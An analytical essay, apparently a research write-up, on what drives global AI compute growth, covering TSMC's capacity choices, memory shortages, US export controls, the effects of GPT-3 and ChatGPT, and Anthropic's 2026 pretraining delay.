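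TSMC worries about building too much capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, which showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked that they could afford the chips.

Even honest forecasts from TSMC's customers can add up to more chips than the market needs. In July Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three cloud companies each expect to win half of a market that needs 10 million chips, they will ask for 15 million in total. If a manufacturer built enough capacity to meet all three forecasts, a third of it would sit idle. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of total demand, which weakens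 the influence of any one customer's forecast.

Customers still have a large influence as a group. Morningstar, an investment research firm, attributes TSMC's July budget increase to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. TSMC's own effect is the difference between the capacity it builds and what a bolder or more cautious manufacturer would have built for the same customers.

### Whether TSMC's caution caused the shortage

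In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson blames the shortage on TSMC's low investment in 2023 and 2024 and calls the company a brake on the growth of AI. The timing is consistent with this, because factories started in those years would have begun producing by about 2026. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. TSMC's capital spending rose by only about a third between 2023 and 2025.

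A moderately larger budget at TSMC might have greatly increased the supply of AI accelerators. If TSMC had invested $40 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, it would have spent roughly $20 billion more than it did, or 12% of its total investment from 2021 to 2025. Suppose this had raised its total capacity by 8%. AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so if they had received all the extra capacity, their supply of wafers could have been more than 40% larger.

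But extra wafers would not have produced many more AI chips in 2025, because packaging and memory were scarcer than wafers. TSMC could have expanded packaging too, but it does not make the memory. Its caution about expanding therefore explains the wafer shortage of 2026 better than it explains the whole shortage of AI chips since 2023.

Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational. Most of a chip manufacturer's costs come from building factories, which it has to pay for even if the customers never arrive. If it builds too little, much of the loss falls on cloud companies that cannot serve their own customers. TSMC therefore has a reason to build less than would be best for the industry, and Thompson argues that only the threat of losing business to Samsung or Intel would change this.

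The evidence since January is mixed. Wei said in July that he considers competitors in every expansion decision, and in October that TSMC did not intend to leave opportunities to others. But he also welcomed a rival packaging technology, because it would relieve TSMC's shortage and help it sell more wafers. When Thompson wrote, TSMC planned to invest about 32% more in 2026 than in 2025. By July the planned increase was about 52%, although higher tool prices explained some of the difference.

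### Memory makers and ASML

More of memory makers' gains from the shortage have come from higher prices. Wei said in July that he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which had reached 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Such profits give memory makers the money and motive to expand, but a new factory takes years. In the meantime, they can make more memory for AI by making less for PCs and phones.

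ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced that it would expand its capacity to make these machines for 2028. Chipmakers must then install them, so most of the additional chips would come even later.

ASML's decision will increase the number of AI chips only if a shortage of its machines would otherwise have limited production. TSMC does not expect this to happen at its own factories. The extra machines may matter more to Samsung and Intel, which would need them to compete with TSMC. ASML also cannot make its customers adopt better machines before they want to. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use the newest type, High-NA, because Wei expects the technology to be mature and affordable enough for mass production by then.

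### Choosing which customers get the chips

Suppliers also decide who gets the chips they already make. Chen reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, but that Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, had gained more 3-nanometre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. If the computing power of all AI chips sold grew at its usual rate of 2.5x a year, it rose by 26% that quarter, and the TPUs' share of it grew to nearly 1.6 times its previous level. But shipments can vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

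These shifts mainly change who can train large models. The table uses an imaginary manufacturer with 100 units of capacity, 60 for AI chips and 40 for phone chips.

| Decision | Units making AI chips | Change in AI computing power produced |
|---|---|---|
| Move 5 units from Nvidia to Amazon, with equally good chips | 60 | None |
| Move 5 units from Nvidia to Amazon, whose chips yield 20% less computing per wafer | 60 | −1.7% |
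| Move 5 units from phones to AI | 65 | +8.3% |
| Build 5 more units for AI | 65 | +8.3% |

Switching production capacity from phone chips to AI chips adds as much AI compute as building the same amount of new capacity, and is faster, but the manufacturer can do this only until the phone capacity runs out. TSMC also has to divide advanced wafers between accelerators and the ordinary processors that work alongside them. Wei says AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors, so using every wafer for accelerators could leave data centres short of them.

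Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on TSMC to make its chips. While TSMC's capacity is fixed, Nvidia mostly influences who gets the chips. If it delivered 100,000 chips to Meta instead of Microsoft, Meta could train a larger model sooner, and OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft, might have to wait. Nvidia can increase the total supply of computing power by designing chips that get more of it from each wafer, or by persuading its suppliers to expand.

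### Long contracts and prepayments

Chip designers are trying to reserve supply years ahead. *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* (Liu, 2026) reports that customers choosing a supplier now consider secure capacity as well as technical strength and cost. But a contract increases the total supply of chips only if it leads a manufacturer to build capacity it would not have built otherwise; if not, it only determines who gets the chips.

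Suppose a factory will earn its owner a profit of *G* if demand arrives and lose *L* if it does not. The owner expects to come out ahead if the probability of demand, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a possible profit of $20 billion and a possible loss of $15 billion, *p* has to exceed 43%. A customer might pay $10 billion in advance, with no refund. If demand arrives, the payment counts towards the customer's chips and the profit stays the same. If demand does not arrive, the owner loses only $5 billion, so *p* has to exceed just 20%. An owner who thought the chance of demand was 30% would build the factory only with the prepayment, but an owner who put it at 70% would build it either way.

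TSMC is probably closer to the second case for the next few years. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he does not rule out a dip before then. TSMC also had $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, so it hardly needs customers' money to build. Large buyers could have more effect by underwriting a weaker manufacturer, such as Intel. Thompson thinks they should, but he acknowledges that they hesitate because getting a chip working on another company's process takes years and the result may be worse than TSMC's.

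OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix are an unusually large attempt to secure supply. In October 2025 the two companies signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. *OpenAI's $7 Billion Australia Push*, a page from the data centre contractor Introl, describes a commitment of 900,000 memory wafers a month. This description probably overstates how firm the deal was, because a letter of intent normally leaves binding volumes and prices to a later contract.

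The agreements could not have added much memory in their first two years. Even if Samsung and SK Hynix had started building new factories the same month, they would not have opened before late 2027. Until then, nearly all of OpenAI's memory would have to come from factories that already existed or were already planned. Introl also mentions a 60–70% rise in the price of server memory, which suggests scarcity but does not show how much of that scarcity OpenAI caused. The high profits Wei described gave the memory makers strong reasons to expand even without OpenAI.

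A buyer can even pay for the factory itself. Elon Musk plans to do this with his Terafab project, and in October 2026 TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. Such a deal could shift the risk of overbuilding from TSMC to the buyer, but the factory would still need tools and trained engineers.

### US export controls and China's compute

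Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Chinese companies still build data centres, but the controls have made it harder to fill them with fast chips.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls.

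Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the size of Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images, its cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available to Huawei. In August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the world's largest data centre had two years earlier. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, still fewer than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with roughly 900 at OpenAI, so Huawei needs nearly twice as much power for the same computing.

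One site cannot show how much compute China has in total, and Chinese companies might have built smaller data centres than American ones even without the controls. Other large sites are also planned. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek's data centre would have nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger has now.

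Huawei's limited memory supply is better evidence that the controls matter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Huawei's computing output in 2028 would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply would raise that to only about 11%.

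### Whether the controls reduced the world total

When TSMC has more orders than it can fill, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for chips it cannot sell to China. In October 2025, TSMC told analysts that its AI business could still grow more than 40% a year if the Chinese market remained restricted, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China, show that the adjustment takes time. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, after the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, Nvidia sold none in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold about $650 million worth elsewhere, but total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all data centre computing products fell only 1%, to $33.8 billion, so its sales of other chips must have risen by about $3.7 billion. Many of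 those sales would have happened anyway. Some finished H20s probably sat unused for a while, but Nvidia could use later wafers and memory for chips it was allowed to sell.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so this would equal roughly 37 Horingers. But if memory and packaging were already scarce, most of that computing power would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The world total could fall slightly if Nvidia would otherwise have used the same parts in newer, more powerful chips.

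The controls probably reduce the world's total compute more by holding back Chinese manufacturing. Suppose that without them Huawei could produce ten times as much in 2028. Its output would rise from 1% to 10% of Nvidia's, and the world's compute would reach later milestones less than five weeks sooner. The tenfold increase is an illustration, but the controls would have to prevent a very large amount of Chinese production to change the total much.

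Over a longer period, losing Chinese customers also gives TSMC and its suppliers less reason to expand. If Chinese buyers would have taken 10% of the world's AI chips and the demand elasticity is 0.8, shutting them out lowers production by about 2% if the supply elasticity is 0.2, and by about 7% if it is 2. But the controls also encourage China to build its own factories, which could eventually offset some of the loss. So far, the controls have probably changed where compute grows much more than how fast.

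Governments can influence TSMC more directly by supporting its factories, but this can also move production without adding to it. TSMC says it chooses overseas sites partly for government support. It expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 4 percentage points over the next several years, so an Arizona factory probably costs more to run than a similar one in Taiwan. American support raises world chip production only if it leads TSMC to build more factories overall.

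Taiwan's government may have more influence on the total through its electricity policy. When an analyst asked in January whether data centres would have enough power, Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, because TSMC needed plenty of it to expand. If a power shortage there permanently cut the world's output of AI chips by 10%, later milestones would arrive about six weeks late.

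## Whether GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed the trend

Nobody has measured how much one developer's success raises its rivals' spending on compute, but some releases offer evidence. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much language models could gain from a larger training run, and ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how many people would use a language model. DeepSeek's R1 suggested in January 2025 that developers might need less compute, because it performed well with comparatively little.

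### How early GPT-3 arrived

Ben Cottier examined GPT-3's influence in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of nine such models. He drew on published papers and conversations with researchers. He used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, if asked just before OpenAI published it in May 2020.

| Method | Expected date | 90% interval | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
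|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | August 2021 – April 2023 | 25 | 30% |
| Trend for unusually large models | July 2020 | December 2019 – May 2021 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | July 2020 – March 2022 | 12 | 20% |

The average trend probably gives too late a date, since the largest model at any time lies well above the average. The second method corrects for this by estimating when a model ten times above the trend line would have reached GPT-3's size. Cottier chose the factor of ten by looking at a chart on which deviations of that size were common. The third estimate comes from a researcher at an AI safety lab, who told him that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

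The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months, so Cottier concluded that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI was more willing than its rivals to pay for such a large run.

The estimates behind the average differ widely. The method Cottier trusted most puts GPT-3 only two months early, and without the first method the average falls to about five months. Cottier also warned that his interval was probably too narrow, because the first two estimates use the same data and so are not independent.

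An unexpectedly large model also doesn't necessarily lead other developers to increase their compute faster. DeepMind's Go-playing models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than most models of their time. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, including them in the data makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Most of their compute went into simulating games, so developers working on other problems had little reason to copy their scale.

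### GPT-3's effect on DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If their training compute was growing 5x a year, a six-month gain means their largest language models at any given date used 2.2 times as much compute as they otherwise would have. The ends of the interval correspond to 1.1 and 11 times as much.

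The two labs could have built such a model earlier. Cottier found that they had the computing power, data and engineers, but mainly lacked the insight that scaling up language models would be so useful and predictable. A former DeepMind researcher agrees in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that DeepMind clearly had the technical ability and resources. A demonstration of the benefits of scaling could therefore have had a large effect on both labs.

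DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but the project had started before the paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 also in October 2019. Irving did not specify whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the publicity that followed, and Cottier could not separate these causes either.

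Cottier was similarly unsure whether public excitement changed any particular lab's research plans. Much of that excitement came weeks after the paper, when people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples of what it could do.

Irving's account and the safety researcher's comment both support some acceleration, but neither is strong evidence for 6 months in particular. People inside a lab may not know what their managers would have approved without GPT-3. Cottier gave the same estimate of 6 months, with the same interval of 1 to 18 months, for how long another developer would have taken to discover a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had published neither. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data.

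Knowing that GPT-3 worked was not enough for developers with less money to replicate it. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months later. EleutherAI's volunteers also tried, but did not reach GPT-3's size with their donated compute, which undercuts their earlier claim that if they could build such a model, almost anyone could. Cottier identified access to compute as the main obstacle for such groups, and publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up imitation.

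GPT-3 probably had very little immediate effect on the world's compute stock. Its final training run cost about $12 million, and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Even a dozen projects of this size would have been small next to the roughly $2.7 billion of AI chips that Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2022. However, GPT-3 may have changed how soon developers made large training runs with chips they could already buy.

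### The surge in chip sales after ChatGPT

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, compared with 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and says that Nvidia's new H100 led it.

The H100 made computing cheaper, but not by enough to cause a surge by itself. It was about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, at roughly twice the price, so a dollar bought around 50% more computing. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, the combined computing power of the main AI chips sold by Nvidia and Google rose 5.9x between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, while spending on them rose 4.5x. Better value for money therefore accounts for only about a 1.3x increase.

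The timing also points to demand. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's chips, including versions made for China.

| Quarter | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 92,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 | $5.8 billion |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | $9.2 billion |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | $11.4 billion |

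Nvidia began selling H100s in the third quarter of 2022, but total spending stayed flat for the next two quarters as buyers replaced A100s with H100s. Spending then more than doubled in the second quarter of 2023, after ChatGPT became popular and OpenAI released GPT-4. Nvidia may have had too few H100s to sell at first, so some of the later spending may have come from customers who had wanted them earlier. But a better chip alone would not normally lead buyers to more than quadruple their budgets within a year.

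In 2023, AI chips were a small part of TSMC's business and manufacturers had more capacity to shift from other products, so production responded to demand much faster than it seems able to in 2026.

How far this surge brought the compute stock forward depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Nvidia's sales of computing power had grown 2.5x in 2023, they would have reached 193,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter. Actual sales were 2.3 times that, which put them 11 months ahead at that growth rate. But sales were unusually flat in 2022, perhaps because customers were waiting for the H100. If sales had instead grown 2.5x a year from the second quarter of 2022, they would have reached about 280,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and actual sales were only six months ahead of that.

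Growth then settled at a lower rate, so the surge looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting acceleration. But growth might have been slower than 2.5x a year without ChatGPT, in which case its effect has kept growing.

### How much of the surge was due to OpenAI

OpenAI's own purchases were too small to explain the surge. Epoch AI estimates that the company had around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, including those acquired in earlier years, while Nvidia sold about 1.1 million during 2023. If ChatGPT caused most of the increase, it did so by making cloud companies, rival developers and their investors willing to spend more. This is the clearest case of a developer having a much larger effect than its share of compute would suggest.

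However, other companies could have released a popular chatbot. Google had described LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in January 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google held LaMDA back mainly for ethical reasons. If a rival would otherwise have launched an equally successful chatbot six months after ChatGPT, OpenAI's release brought the surge forward by at most about six months, however much the surge added.

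Nobody knows how long that would have taken. Google's caution suggests that it might have waited much longer if OpenAI had not forced it to respond, though smaller companies were also building language models and had less reputation to lose. An effect of several months on the compute stock is plausible, which is far larger than the few days an order of 100,000 chips would produce but much smaller than the whole boom.

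### Whether training runs surged as well

The sixfold growth in chip sales in 2023 did not produce sixfold growth in frontier training runs. Epoch AI tested for changes in the growth of training compute up to May 2024 and found no clear acceleration. Training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year after February 2022, but the 90% interval was wide, from 1.5x to 11.8x.

A comparison with GPT-3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, gives a similar result. The table shows GPT-3's training compute extrapolated from its release at 4x and 5x a year, alongside estimates for later models.

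| Model | Release | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release could not have affected GPT-4's training compute. Gemini Ultra could have been a response to ChatGPT, but Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Google had sped up beyond its earlier trend. Grok 4 is the best test of the three, because xAI trained it after the new chips had reached data centres. Its training compute also falls between the two predictions. Developers may have kept larger runs secret.

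Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also grew steadily, by 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025. Most of the additional chips therefore probably went to serving users and building more large clusters, rather than to expanding the largest one. The additional clusters let developers such as xAI, founded in 2023, train at the frontier.

This does not rule out an effect on training runs. As each run became more expensive, developers may have needed the revenue and investment that followed ChatGPT just to keep training compute growing 5x a year. In that case, ChatGPT prevented a slowdown, and the trend would look as smooth as if ChatGPT had had no effect.

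### The forecast of a slowdown

Lohn and Musser (2022), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted such a slowdown in *AI and Compute*, less than a year before ChatGPT. They started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5x a year. They argued that this growth could last two or three more years at most, for three reasons.

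At Google's cloud prices of the time, the largest model on the trend line would cost $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. A doubling of computing per dollar every two years would delay the second date by only 11 months.

Lohn and Musser projected that by the end of 2025, one training run would need every AI accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. They assumed that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year, which they said was probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold fewer than one million of its main AI chips in 2022, though Lohn and Musser also counted weaker chips.

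Large models no longer fit on one processor, so thousands of processors have to exchange results continually. Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the training of models like GPT-3 over many more chips.

Read literally, the forecast was correct. Training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, less than half the old rate. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months until July 2025, the largest model would have used almost a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. The slowdown began before ChatGPT, and Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 already used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend.

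The old trend may also have been too steep. It covered the years in which AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero appeared, and when Epoch AI excluded those two systems, it found that frontier growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers had been using only a small part of the compute they could afford, so they could increase their use very quickly until their experiments needed large dedicated clusters.

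Lohn and Musser's broader conclusion was less accurate. They expected progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications, and warned that using ever more compute would soon stop being the dominant strategy. It remained the dominant strategy, with compute growing 5x a year.

ChatGPT explains only part of the continued growth in compute. Before its release, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about half the compute that Lohn and Musser had projected for a model 100 times as large as GPT-3, so growth continued after GPT-3 without revenue from a popular chatbot. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had also been growing for years before ChatGPT. Engineers solved many of the problems of coordinating large numbers of processors. Microsoft and Nvidia used 4,480 processors for Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021, and xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips a few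 years later. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, compared with every four years in Lohn and Musser's main assumption.

From 2023 onwards, ChatGPT mattered more for the other two limits, money and chip production. Lohn and Musser compared training costs with the costs of government science projects, but a commercial developer can recover its costs from customers. Google and Meta could have paid for billion-dollar runs from their advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have done so without users, or investors who expected users. Without ChatGPT or something similar, training compute might have grown more slowly after 2023, particularly at the companies that now lead.

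### Spending after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 just before the largest chip buyers reported their financial results, so those companies had to explain their plans to investors who were asking whether good models still needed so much compute.

| Company | Investment in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | When it set the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $105 billion | Announced after the shock |
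| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | Announced after the shock |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $60–65 billion | Days before, then confirmed |
| Microsoft | – | $80 billion (year to June 2025) | Confirmed after the shock |

The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, except for the lower end of Meta's range. Amazon's 2024 figure follows from the 35% increase reported in that article. *Microsoft, Meta CEOs Vow to Keep Spending Big on AI Despite DeepSeek* gives Microsoft's plan and reports that the company expected to spend more the following year.

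Meta's plan is weak evidence because the company announced it a few days before the market reacted to DeepSeek, as MarketBeat's *Microsoft and Meta's AI Investment Plans Are Full Steam Ahead* points out. Microsoft's is also weak evidence because its financial year was more than half over. Alphabet and Amazon are better tests because they announced their plans later. After Microsoft and Meta had reported, UBS still expected the four companies to invest $280 billion in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. Once Alphabet and Amazon had announced their plans, the total was about $325 billion. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025) notes that Alphabet's plan exceeded Wall Street's expectations.

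Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so they might have been unable to change their plans within a few weeks. But they had the rest of the year to do so, and they spent more. UBS's figures imply that $325 billion would have been an increase of about 45%, while Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' investment rose by about 70% in 2025.

The companies argued that cheaper models would not reduce their need for chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied that cheaper models would lower overall spending. The New York Times' *What DeepSeek?* (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that the company had more than a billion users to serve and that large data centres would be an advantage over a small, nimble competitor. Microsoft and Google said they could move capacity between uses if demand changed. All of them had an interest in defending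 their existing investments, and their share prices fell after the results. But their later spending matched what they said.

R1 is an imperfect test of the demonstration effect because it also gave American companies a strong new competitor, which may have increased their spending. Its low cost may not have surprised them much. UBS estimated that the cost of training a language model should fall by 75% a year and considered DeepSeek's previous model, V3, consistent with that, so a well-informed buyer would have had little reason to change its plans.

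The episode therefore fits the idea that demonstrations matter less to companies already convinced that scaling is worthwhile. The largest buyers were probably convinced by 2025, but Google and DeepMind were not in 2020.

### Why a smooth trend proves little

Training compute has grown steadily despite changes in leadership and strategy, and people who think individual developers hardly matter often cite this as evidence. But individual models vary much more than the trend line suggests. Cottier found that models using ten times as much compute as the trend predicted were common, and Google's 2016 translation system GNMT used about 350 times as much. At 5x a year, tenfold growth takes ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. If one developer moved a record forward by a year, its model would use only five times as much compute as expected, which would not stand out.

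Averaging over many models makes smaller shifts easier to find. Models among the ten largest of their time also scatter less around their trend. In Epoch AI's simple growth models, this group's average squared error on a logarithmic scale is less than a quarter of that for all notable models. If notable models typically deviate from their trend by a factor of ten, the largest ones deviate by a factor of about three, or eight months of growth. The six-month acceleration that Cottier estimates for GPT-3 would still be hard to see.

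Such a shift has little effect on the measured growth rate. If training compute would otherwise have grown 5x a year for six years, losing six months because nobody demonstrated the value of scale would lower average growth to 4.4x a year (5^(5.5/6)), which is still inside Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x. Losing a full year would lower it to 3.8x, just below that interval.

The choice of data can have a similar effect. With the records available in mid-2020, Epoch AI would have estimated growth at 3.2x a year from all notable models and 6.9x from frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give predictions of training compute for March 2023 that differ by a factor of almost nine. GPT-4 lies between the two predictions, so it could count as either early or late, depending on which rate a forecaster had used in 2020.

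More precise data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that growth could look equally steady whether or not OpenAI made a difference. If every developer builds on the largest run so far, a delay to one record also delays the later ones, and the trend then continues along a parallel line. An observer who saw only that delayed history would still find steady growth and might conclude that no single company could have changed it.

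## What happens when one developer holds back

There is much less evidence about restraint than about success, because frontier developers have rarely chosen to slow down. Two did in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after security failures, and Anthropic later postponed a training run, though no incident had forced it to.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest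 AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is unsatisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic continued much of its other work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers can still use the existing Claude models. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and inference teams to safety and security work. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though none of these measures involves giving up chips.

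Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic had released two models on 9 November, so a natural gap between large runs is plausible, but outsiders cannot check this from public information.

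### The estimated effect on capabilities

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is low mainly because it assumes that research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on a smaller scale, with help from existing models, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Final training runs also use only a small part of a developer's research compute (about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate), so postponing one leaves most of that compute available for other research.

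This forecast and Amodei's remark that research will make up far from all of the delay can both be true. Amodei was describing Anthropic's next model, while the forecast concerns the date when AI becomes dangerous, which may depend on later models. A six-week delay could therefore lose Anthropic much of its lead and still barely change that date.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, because the wait recurs with every new model.

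Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table also includes the longer waits that Amodei recommends for legislation.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
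| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

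Waiting to use a new model has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best existing one, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even if every wait stopped research completely, six of them would add only 84 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

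Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer waits are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the forecasting model is right.

All of these figures describe when AI reaches certain abilities, not how fast compute grows. A developer could wait 14 days without cancelling any chip orders or shrinking any training runs. It could also cut its chip orders sharply with little effect on its models for a year, because it would still have its existing chips.

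### Four kinds of restraint

How restraint affects compute depends on what happens to the chips.

| Kind of restraint | Developer's largest training run | World's compute stock |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a run | Later, and perhaps larger | No direct change |
| Using the chips for other work | Smaller while the policy lasts | No direct change, but new revenue may pay for more chips |
| Cancelling chip orders | Smaller | Slightly smaller, since other buyers take most of the chips |
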